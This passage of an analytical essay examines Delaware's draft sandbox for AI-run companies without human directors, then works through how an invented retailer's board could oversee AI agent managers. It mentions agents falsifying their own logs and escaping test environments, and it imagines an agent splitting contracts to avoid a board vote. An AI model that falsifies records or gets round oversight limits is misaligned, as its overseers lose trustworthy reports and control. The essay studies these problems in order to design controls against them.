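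In the sandbox, the member must be a Delaware company, not a person. The AIC could resemble the self-driving subsidiary that Armour and Eidenmüller imagined. If the member is a corporation, its directors owe their duty of oversight to that corporation, not to the AIC. They may give little attention to an AIC that can cost their company at most $250,000.

### Capital, records and a committee in place of directors

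| A board's job | At an ordinary Delaware corporation | At an AIC in the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing management | Directors appoint the officers | The member chooses the agent, and a state committee approves the trial |
| Limiting management | Directors set budgets and reserved powers | The stated purpose, the operating agreement and the committee's conditions |
| Watching for danger | Directors must set up a reporting system | The agent keeps records that the member and officials may inspect |
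| Stopping management | Directors can overrule or dismiss officers | The member, state officials or the Court of Chancery can end the trial or close the company |

The committee would have ten voting members. Four would be the Secretary of State, the Attorney General, the Chief Justice of the Delaware Supreme Court and the chair of the AI Commission. The governor would appoint two lawyers and two people with AI experience, and the Secretary of State would appoint two more members. Four legislators would attend without a vote.

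The Secretary of State or someone she designates would have ten business days to review an application, consult the relevant agencies and make a recommendation. The committee would normally decide within 30 days of the application, and the applicant could not appeal. The committee would judge whether the applicant understands its own project and has a sufficient plan to test, monitor and end it. It could attach conditions but would not have to examine the agent itself.

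Applicants may ask for exemptions from state rules, but the agency that enforces a rule can refuse to exempt them from it. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the subcommittee, and Allan Kyle, another member, told Spotlight Delaware that they could not predict which exemptions companies would want.

In the sandbox, the draft would let an AIC deal only with companies and other organisations, not individual consumers. Before dealing with an organisation, the AIC would have to disclose who its member is, when the trial ends, where to complain, that the state does not endorse it, and that it and its member have liability protection. A supplier could then ask for payment in advance or refuse the deal, but these disclosures would not help a pedestrian injured by an AIC's delivery robot.

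The draft lets an AIC run any lawful business except banking. When Zeberkiewicz was asked whether an AIC could run a small nuclear power plant, he said "fair enough", but he didn't believe a company would do this in practice. The committee could refuse such an application, but the draft does not require it to.

Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), an overview by a Canadian law firm, describes a stricter safeguard. Each AIC would have limits encoded in its software before launch, and the agent would check every planned activity against them. Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026) reports that Representative Krista Griffith, who sits on the subcommittee, described another safeguard to reporters in October, in which a lawyer would review the agent's logs. The June draft requires neither, though later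 versions or the committee's own rules may include both. An encoded limit would be an improvement if it worked outside the agent's control, because it could block a harmful payment, while the stated purpose mainly gives officials and courts grounds to act afterwards.

The Secretary of State or her designee could suspend a trial immediately and order the AIC dissolved if there were reasonable grounds to believe that its member was about to break the law. An official could therefore act much faster than a board that meets every 51 days. The member could appeal to the committee, whose decision would be final. A creditor, the Attorney General or the Secretary of State could also ask the Court of Chancery to dissolve an AIC for cause, for instance because it had too little capital or was acting outside its purpose. The court could choose a milder remedy instead.

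The sandbox would last 30 months, with up to 24 months for each trial, and the act would expire 36 months after enactment unless legislators extended it. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez write that legislators would by then have "a full record" for deciding what to do next. But interim reports are optional, and the committee's final report is not due until six months after the last trial ends, so it could appear after the act has expired.

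### Whether the committee could become nominal

The draft does not limit how many AICs the committee may admit. If the committee's ten voting members each worked 100 hours a year, they would have 1,000 hours in total, so they could spend 100 hours on each of ten AICs or one hour on each of 1,000. By comparison, ten directors of a large public company who each work 242 hours a year spend about 2,400 hours on that one company.

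Applications could also arrive faster than the committee could read them. If 100 came in one month and each took two hours to read, every member would need 200 hours, more than a full-time job. The committee could extend its deadline once by 30 days. The Chief Justice and the other three members who serve by virtue of their office could send deputies. The committee could also hire staff to read the applications and pay them from its application fees, which must roughly cover its costs. But the members would then vote on summaries, as many directors do.

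The Secretary of State would have a large share of the power. She would chair the committee, recommend how it should decide each application and set the minimum capital. She and her two appointees would have three votes. The governor, who also appoints her, would choose four other members. Together, these seven people would have seven of the ten votes, and six are enough for any decision. The governor and the Secretary could remove their own committee appointees at any time.

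Patibanda-Sanchez also hopes AICs will raise money for the state. Fees and taxes on companies bring Delaware more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue. The trial would add little, since even 1,000 AICs paying the proposed $1,000 annual tax would raise $1 million. She has said she would like to move the law out of the sandbox if the test goes well, and most of the revenue would come after that. This gives her reason to want the trial to succeed, but also to keep out a company that might cause a scandal.

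More seriously, the committee would depend on the member for information. The member would report adverse events and supply records on request, while the agent would write the log of its own actions. Fasken asks how anyone can verify compliance if the agent can influence the evidence. Some of OpenAI's agents tried to falsify their own records in July, so the concern is realistic. A separate system that records payments and messages as they leave the AIC would be better evidence than the agent's account, but the draft does not require one.

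Outsiders would struggle to tell whether the committee's control was real. The draft exempts many of the committee's records from Delaware's freedom of information law, as Quinn notes in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (2026), and requires members to keep them confidential. The committee could publish how many applications it refused, but that number would not show whether it had refused the right ones. An independent auditor could test this by planting flawed applications among the sound ones and calculating the committee's J, the measure used earlier for board votes.

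### The dispute over the bill

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that companies will use AI agents to trade regardless of the law. They say that giving an agent a legal identity creates a defined target for claims, and that if the United States offers no legal home for such businesses, they will move offshore, beyond the reach of any court. Callahan adds that agents already make transactions with nobody clearly accountable when things go wrong.

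These are good reasons to register businesses run by agents, but weaker reasons to let them operate without human directors. People can already bring claims against a company that uses an agent, because the agent acts on the company's behalf. The offshore argument is stronger for people who want to hide who owns a business, but they have little reason to enter a sandbox that requires a named member, capital and records.

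Lawrence Cunningham of the University of Delaware told WHYY in *‘Not putting brakes on’* that the state would be "irresponsible to ignore this", given how many companies form there. He was warier of Argentina's plan, which is consistent if he sees the sandbox as a way to study such companies before allowing them widely.

Patibanda-Sanchez says Delaware is trying to define who is liable, not to shield anyone from liability. Zeberkiewicz, however, told Spotlight Delaware that a company's incentive to enter the sandbox would be to test an autonomous business with a liability shield. David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, worries about "outsourcing liability" and calls the AIC a "solution in search of a problem". Andrew Baker of the University of California expects an "overly generous liability shield" that nobody has properly justified, according to TechRadar's *This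 US state wants to let AI set up and run an*. Whether Hoffman and Baker are right depends partly on how a court would apply the rule about adding capital.

Fasken also reports the objection that an AIC would have no human managers with a conscience, or with jobs and reputations to lose. Members could feel some of this pressure, but those who had no part in a harmful decision would feel less than a manager would.

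The law professor Christopher Bruner told WHYY that the proposal has "no overarching regulatory plan" for dealing with the harm AICs could do. He hopes the gatekeepers would refuse dangerous applicants, but sees little in the proposal about whom they would admit.

Callahan told WHYY that recent incidents in which AI agents escaped their test environments involved technical sandboxes, which are sealed computing environments, whereas Delaware's sandbox would be a set of legal rules. He compared the technical kind to a firewall and the legal kind to a fire code, and said nobody scraps the fire code when a fire gets through a wall. Unlike a fire code, which states how long a wall must resist fire and is backed by building inspections, the June draft sets no comparable standard for an agent and requires no inspection before it starts work. Norm Ai executives concede in background material obtained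 by WHYY that agents' behaviour "may not be fully predictable" in every situation.

Norm Ai has a commercial interest in how Delaware writes the rules. It leads the public-private partnership developing the framework for companies that want to use AICs. Norm Ai's *Supervisory AI* advertises a product that checks each of an agent's actions against the law and keeps an independent record. If Delaware required the advance checks that Fasken describes, every AIC would need something similar. Norm Ai's interest does not make the idea bad, since such a product could also reduce the problem of agents writing their own logs. But the state should let other suppliers compete and have someone independent test whether the checks work.

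Delaware Public Media reports that Delaware paid the firm $10,000 for consulting in September 2026. Nay does not sit on the subcommittee, and Griffith says its work was separate from the Secretary of State's. Two of the subcommittee's members, Callahan and Kyle, are partners in an AI consulting business.

The links between the state and Norm Ai drew the attention of James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House of Representatives' main investigative committee. He wrote in a letter on 26 October that the plan could protect powerful AI companies and their investors from responsibility for "reckless harmful actions". According to WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware’s lack of transparency on AI-run companies*, he also feared that hidden interests could use the rules to exclude competitors. He gave Delaware until 9 November to hand over documents, including "internal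 AI chat logs".

Three days later Meyer questioned why a congressman would write to him so close to an election, and said the state would do what was right for its people. But some doubts come from inside Delaware. State Representative Frank Burns thinks the liability protection would encourage companies to use riskier models. He also fears that Congress could take over corporate law altogether, which would cost Delaware far more than AICs could earn it.

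Griffith reported in late October that the full AI Commission still had questions about the draft and had not sent it to the governor or the legislature. Nobody had introduced it by 19 November, according to Quinn, and Fasken expects it to wait until legislators return in January 2027. Because the bill imposes a tax and fees, it would need the votes of three-fifths of the members of each chamber, or 25 in the House and 13 in the Senate.

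## A worked example: one board supervising agent managers

Delaware's draft does without directors, but most companies that adopt agent managers will still have a board. Take an invented company called Brackwell, which sells kitchen appliances online and has sales of $600 million a year. Its agent managers set prices, order stock, sign supply contracts and handle complaints. They make 300,000 decisions a quarter. Brackwell's eight directors have 500 hours a quarter between them, or about 250 hours each a year, which is normal for a public company. If they did nothing except read decisions, they would have:

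500 hours × 3,600 seconds ÷ 300,000 decisions = 6 seconds per decision

Six seconds is five times as long as Cigna's doctors reportedly took, but nobody can judge a contract that quickly. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) points out that sending every action to a human reviewer would satisfy the letter of the EU's oversight rule while defeating its purpose. Brackwell's directors therefore have to do most of their supervising before the agents act. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues for such advance oversight and asks who should be responsible for it. At Brackwell, the board has to take much of that responsibility, because an outside supplier can't know how much the company can afford to lose.

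In one quarter, four things go wrong:

- Agents wrongly refuse a refund 300 times, or once in every 1,000 decisions.
- Agents file three reports of burning toasters as delivery complaints.
- A purchasing agent signs twelve contracts, each worth $90,000, with a supplier that no director has heard of.
- A pricing error loses $50,000 an hour over a holiday weekend.

### Records that somebody else made

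Brackwell has three internal auditors. At first they answer to the agent that manages finance, which sends them a monthly extract from the accounts. The board then takes over hiring the auditors and setting their budget, and has them take records directly from the payment system, the warehouse and the complaints inbox.

The new reporting line still doesn't reveal the problem with the toasters, because the auditors receive an exact copy of what the agents recorded, and the agents recorded three delivery complaints. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from a Singapore government agency, tells companies to make sure nobody can delete the record of an agent's failures. This is good advice, but it doesn't help when the agent never recorded a failure.

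The auditors need to compare the agents' records with records that somebody else made. When they match payments against the warehouse's delivery scans, they find 40 payments for goods that never arrived. For complaints, they search the customers' words instead of relying on the category the agent assigned. Software can run these comparisons on every transaction, so the auditors don't need to sample. But the method works only where a second record exists. Nothing outside the conversation shows whether a customer deserved a refund, so someone has to read the conversation.

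PwC's *Board oversight of AI transformation* (2026) reports that only 18% of directors rate the figures they receive linking AI's results, its risks and the company's performance as good or excellent. PwC suggests that boards track how many significant AI incidents staff escalate to senior leaders. This number falls when fewer things go wrong, but also when managers report less, so Brackwell's auditors give the directors their own count as well. If management escalated two incidents and the auditors found five, the directors know to ask about the other three.

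*Rebuilding AI Governance to Oversee Agents* (Bernhardt, 2026) makes a related criticism, that many companies still measure how much a system did rather than what changed as a result. A report that the agents closed 9,000 complaints would look reassuring, even though the total would include the toaster complaints.

### What random checks can find

For the refused refunds, the auditors read a random sample of decisions. If a fault occurs in a share p of decisions, the chance that n checks include at least one case is:

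chance = 1 − (1 − p)^n

To make that chance 95%, the auditors need:

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p), or roughly 3 ÷ p

For a fault that occurs once in 1,000 decisions, that comes to about 3,000 checks. At five minutes each, they take 250 hours, or half of one auditor's working hours for the quarter.

This assumes that auditors recognise every fault they see. If they recognise only 60%, they need about 5,000 checks. If 3,000 checks find nothing, the fault is probably rarer than one in 1,000, but the quarter's decisions could still include a couple of hundred cases.

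The formula changes slightly for very rare faults, because the auditors would be checking a large part of all the decisions. If k faulty decisions are hidden among N, then:

n = N × (1 − 0.05^(1/k))

For the three toaster reports, N is 300,000 and k is 3, so the auditors would need about 190,000 checks.

| Faulty decisions in the quarter | Checks needed for a 95% chance of seeing one | Full-time auditors needed | Chance that 3,000 checks include one |
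|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 300 | 0.05 | Almost 100% |
| 300 | 3,000 | 0.5 | 95% |
| 30 | 28,500 | 5 | 26% |
| 3 | 190,000 | 32 | 3% |

Brackwell will not hire 32 auditors to look for three toasters. A company has to catch rare, serious decisions by their type and size, because random checks suit faults that are common and fairly harmless.

Financial auditors already use a method called monetary unit sampling, which makes larger invoices more likely to be checked. They select individual dollars of spending and check the invoice each one belongs to. If Brackwell spends $90 million a quarter on stock and its auditors select every 100,000th dollar, they will check at most 900 invoices, including every invoice of $100,000 or more.

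To select by kind, Brackwell writes a list of decisions that could do serious harm. It includes any complaint that mentions fire, smoke or injury, any payment above $250,000 and any change to what an agent can access. About 400 decisions a quarter match the list. Six human managers, whom the company keeps mainly to take over in an emergency, review each one before it takes effect. At an hour each, the reviews take 400 of the managers' 3,000 hours a quarter. The auditors do not approve these decisions, because they would then have to audit their own work.

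The list will wrongly flag a customer who wants a kettle in smoke grey, and it may miss one who writes that the toaster "went up like a torch". The company can add words as it learns, but it can't add words for a danger nobody has thought of. So the random checks should continue, even though they are unlikely to find any particular rare case.

Dayos, a software company based in Singapore, sorts its own computer support requests in a similar way, according to IMDA. An agent handles the easiest 60%, such as password resets, without a human engineer, and a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks. For the next 30%, the agent proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. The agent does not handle the riskiest 10%. Occasional audits are reasonable for password resets because anyone can undo a mistake. IMDA does not report how many requests the reviewer reads or how many errors the audits have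 found.

Brackwell's fixed list is cruder than what European law may require. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) reads the EU's AI Act as calling for a case-by-case decision about how much human oversight an agent's action needs. It finds that no existing system for enforcing rules on agents as they run can make that decision.

### Decisions that need the board's vote

A list of reserved powers for a company like Brackwell might include:

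- changing the agents' goals or how the company measures their success
- raising a spending limit or loosening an automatic stop
- replacing the supplier of the agents or the model they run on
- giving an agent access to a new bank account or computer system
- letting agents create other agents or give them authority
- changing how the company keeps its logs, or cutting the auditors' budget
- reducing the number of human managers who could take over
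- committing more than $1 million to one supplier

IMDA's framework supports the first few items. It makes a company's leaders, including board members, responsible for high-level goals, permitted uses, limits on data access and the rules for escalating problems. It also recommends a full review before a company changes an agent's underlying model or gives the agent more autonomy, and a lighter review for small changes such as refining its instructions.

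Suppliers may update a model every month, and directors who meet seven times a year can't vote on each update. Brackwell's board could instead have the auditors run 500 past decisions through the new version and call for a vote only if more than 2% of the answers change. This test would miss changes that affect only new situations, so the board would also need more random checks for a few weeks after each update.

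The last item on the list fails because the payment system compares each contract with the $1 million limit separately. The purchasing agent's twelve contracts total $1.08 million, but each is worth only $90,000. The agent may not have intended to avoid the board. If it has a goal of keeping shelves full, and small contracts go through at once while large ones wait weeks for a vote, it may come to prefer small contracts.

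The system should therefore count everything Brackwell has promised the supplier over the past twelve months. The first eleven contracts come to $990,000, so the twelfth would need a vote. The count should run over any twelve months rather than a calendar year, or an agent could commit $990,000 in December and the same again in January. The system should also treat companies with the same owner as one supplier. Similarly, American banks must add up a customer's cash transactions each day and report them if the total exceeds $10,000.

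Counting totals could take up nearly all of the board's time. Suppose 80 of Brackwell's regular suppliers each receive more than $1 million a year. If every director spends three hours on each vote, 80 votes would take 1,920 of the board's 2,000 hours. The directors could instead approve a yearly list with a ceiling for each regular supplier, and vote separately only on suppliers that are not on it. The unknown supplier would then be easy to notice, whereas the directors might have missed it among 81 votes.

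IMDA's general advice mentions human approval for payments or purchases above a set amount, which leaves the same gap if a company applies it to each payment separately. One of its case studies describes a better control at Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data privacy company that uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director sets a ceiling for the whole transfer, equal to base salaries plus a margin, and secure hardware blocks anything beyond the agent's authority. But this ceiling would not reveal that the agent had overpaid one employee and underpaid another by the same amount.

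### Stopping the agents in time

On the Friday evening before a public holiday, an agent misreads a supplier's currency and begins selling food mixers for less than they cost. Nobody notices the error for 72 hours.

loss = loss per hour × hours until someone stops it = $50,000 × 72 = $3.6 million

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that occasional monitoring does not equip regulators to oversee agents and intervene when necessary. Directors have the same difficulty, as do managers who are away at weekends. Preset limits could have contained the losses at Knight Capital, and they would help here too. Software that stops the pricing agent once losses reach $500,000 would act after ten hours and save Brackwell $3.1 million. It should restore Friday morning's prices instead of closing the shop, so that a false alarm does little harm.

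It will still fail if it calculates losses from the agent's own cost figures, because it will then use the wrong currency too and show a profit. It needs the cost from the supplier's invoices. It could also miss a slow loss. An agent that loses $2,000 an hour loses $48,000 a day, so a counter that restarts every midnight would never reach $500,000, yet the loss over a quarter would be about $4.4 million. A second limit of $750,000 a month would stop the agent after 16 days. Neither limit would respond to burning toasters, which may cost the company nothing until someone sues, so Brackwell adds a rule that pauses sales of a product after two reports of fire involving it.

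IMDA advises companies to refuse an agent's action by default when the people who should approve it are unreachable. This default is right for an unusual payment on a holiday weekend, but it would dangerously delay a recall of the toasters. The board should exempt actions that only pause something or warn customers, since an unnecessary warning usually does less harm than a late one.

After a stop, people have to run the business. IMDA warns that as agents take over entry-level work, employees may lose basic skills and no longer know how to do critical tasks by hand when an agent fails. Reviewing the 400 flagged decisions helps Brackwell's six human managers stay in practice, but it does not teach them to set 20,000 prices under pressure, so the company also needs drills.

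Twice a year, at a time only the auditors and the board's chair know, the auditors trigger a realistic alarm. They measure how long staff take to stop the agents, whether anything keeps running, and how long people need to take over. In the first drill, the manager on duty stops the pricing agent within 25 minutes, but the purchasing agent uses a different account and keeps ordering stock. The human managers then need two days to find an up-to-date price list. By the third drill, everything stops within ten minutes, and four hours later people are running sales at half the normal pace. The auditors also send a forged board order to restart the agents, which the system should refuse because the order lacks the directors' signatures.

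A drill costs sales and annoys people, so management will want to announce it in advance and hold it on a quiet Tuesday morning. Such a drill would be little use, because the pricing error happened at night on a holiday weekend.

### Planting bad proposals

Brackwell's directors now see fewer proposals, but they might still approve whatever they see. The auditors can test this by planting bad proposals, such as a contract with a hidden penalty or a new spending limit based on sales figures that don't add up.

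Suppose one board rejects 18 of 20 planted bad proposals, another rejects 1 of the 20, and both reject 5% of good ones. By the test for nominal control, J is 0.85 for the first board and zero for the second. Twenty cases are enough to distinguish these boards because, allowing for chance, the first board's long-run rate of catching bad proposals is probably between 68% and 99%, while the second's is probably below 25%. But 20 cases are too few to distinguish reliably between a board that caught 18 and a worse one that caught 15.

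Airports have long used this method. Their X-ray machines can insert a picture of a weapon into the image of a real bag and record whether the screener notices. Planting targets also makes them more common, which may keep people alert. In a 2005 laboratory experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people who searched images for tools missed 7% of them when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. A board that catches 18 of 20 bad proposals during a test might therefore do worse when they are rare.

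The directors should know that some proposals are planted, but not which ones. An outside firm or the auditors should write them, because an agent manager could make its own planted proposals easy to spot. The payment system needs a hidden list of them so it can block any that the board approves. The auditors should base some on mistakes that Brackwell or its competitors have made, since invented errors may be easier to find than errors that management's AI and the board's AI share.

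Time is the main obstacle. If each planted proposal takes eight directors three hours, 20 proposals would use 480 hours, almost a full quarter of the board's time. Spreading them over two years would be manageable, but the agents and some directors may have changed by then. Brackwell could plant more cases among the 400 decisions its human managers review, since another 20 would add only 5% to their work. That would test only the managers, so the directors would still need a few cases of their own.

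IMDA suggests that companies track two easier measures, how often people reject or change an agent's actions and how long they take to respond, because a low rate or a short time may be a sign of rubber-stamping. Response time is the more useful of the two, because a director who approves a 30-page contract in 40 seconds has not read it. But a long response time proves little, because the director may have opened the file without reading it.

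### How much the published guidance supports

Guidance published in 2026 matches much of Brackwell's design. In July the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's financial regulator, published a paper with banks and technology companies on safeguards for AI agents in finance. According to Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents*, the paper's premise is that agents act too fast for people to intervene, so firms must set limits beforehand and enforce them in real time. The paper covers what an agent may do, how software checks an action before it happens, and which records the firm keeps. It is a proposal, and Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) stresses that it does not set out what the regulator expects of firms.

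Advisers disagree about whether boards need a special committee. Sanatkumar (2026), a director of several New Zealand companies, warns in *IMHO* that traditional controls may be too slow for agents and suggests a dedicated risk and technology committee. PwC reports that only 17% of S&P 500 boards have a technology committee and argues that oversight should not sit with just one committee. MAS does not require a dedicated AI committee if existing committees provide adequate oversight. MAS's position seems right for a board of eight. Brackwell's problems came from missing records and badly designed limits, and a new committee reading the same reports would not have found the toasters.

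The evidence for these controls is uneven. Knight's losses are a good argument for automatic limits, and the Boeing and Blue Bell cases show what can happen when a board relies on management for bad news. The sampling formulas are plain mathematics, but they do not show whether an auditor will recognise a fault. Drills and planted proposals have the weakest support, which comes from analogy with other fields. Neither PwC nor IMDA reports a trial of either on a board of directors.

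IMDA's case studies are also more precise about savings than about mistakes. Dayos saved $121,000 a year in licence fees, and a financial institution in Hong Kong cut a task from more than 100 hours to 15 minutes. Neither account includes the number of errors that got past the controls. The companies had little reason to volunteer that number, but it is what another board would most need to decide whether to copy them.

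### What the controls cost

Only 400 in 300,000 of Brackwell's decisions wait for a person. Board votes cause longer delays. A competitor could switch to a better model in a day, while Brackwell might wait seven weeks for the next board meeting. The board could let any three directors approve an urgent change within two days, as long as the full board reviews it afterwards.

The yearly cost in money might look like this:

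| Control | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Six human managers | $960,000 |
| Three auditors | $450,000 |
| Ten false stops | $300,000 |
| Separate logs and software to check limits | $210,000 |
| Two drills | $80,000 |
| Total | $2,000,000 |

That is a third of 1% of sales. Suppose a company without these controls has a 20% chance each year of an error like the one over the holiday weekend, and a 1% chance of selling a product that does $300 million of harm. The automatic stop would save $3.1 million per pricing error, or $620,000 a year on average. If the other controls halved the chance of selling the dangerous product, they would prevent $1.5 million of harm a year on average. Together these benefits slightly exceed the cost.

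But if Brackwell has only $100 million to lose, most of the harm from a dangerous product would fall on other people. Preventing that harm would be worth $500,000 a year to the company's owners instead of $1.5 million, and the controls would cost the owners more than they were worth to them. A competitor without controls would save $2 million a year, and its directors would look shrewd in the roughly four years out of five when it had neither kind of accident.

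Boards also hear a lot of advice to hurry. PwC urges directors to ask whether management is moving boldly and quickly enough. It found that large American companies that invested more than 0.5% of revenue in AI beat the median shareholder return in their sector by 21%, while those that invested less fell 2% short. This does not prove that AI spending caused the difference, since successful companies have more to spend. PwC also has an interest in the finding because it sells advice on AI. Its argument that good controls let a company move faster has some merit, because Brackwell could hardly let an agent set prices overnight without an automatic stop.

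The argument is weakest for the six human managers. They account for nearly half the cost, and in a good year they appear to do very little. A company under pressure would probably dismiss them first, and its directors would then hesitate to stop the agents because nobody could take over.

A rule that binds every competitor would reduce this pressure. On 7 October 2026 MAS issued guidelines that apply to all financial institutions in Singapore and hold their boards and senior management responsible for overseeing AI risks. According to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools*, institutions will need an inventory of their AI uses that names the people accountable, and internal procedures for reporting incidents. The guidelines take effect in stages, in October 2027 and October 2028. They let each institution match its controls to its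 risks, so a bank still has some room to spend less. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* adds that MAS will consult in 2027 on whether AI agents need further guidance.

IMDA's framework, which covers other industries, is voluntary. In May 2026 a member of Singapore's parliament asked what would lead the government to turn it into enforceable standards for high-risk sectors. In its reply, the responsible ministry, MDDI (2026), described the framework as guidance.

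An appliance seller like Brackwell would therefore have to resist the pressure itself. Its list of reserved powers helps, because the list covers the limits, the logs, the auditors' budget and the number of human managers. Management could still propose dismissing the six managers, but the directors would have to vote on it and could first ask for the results of the latest drill.
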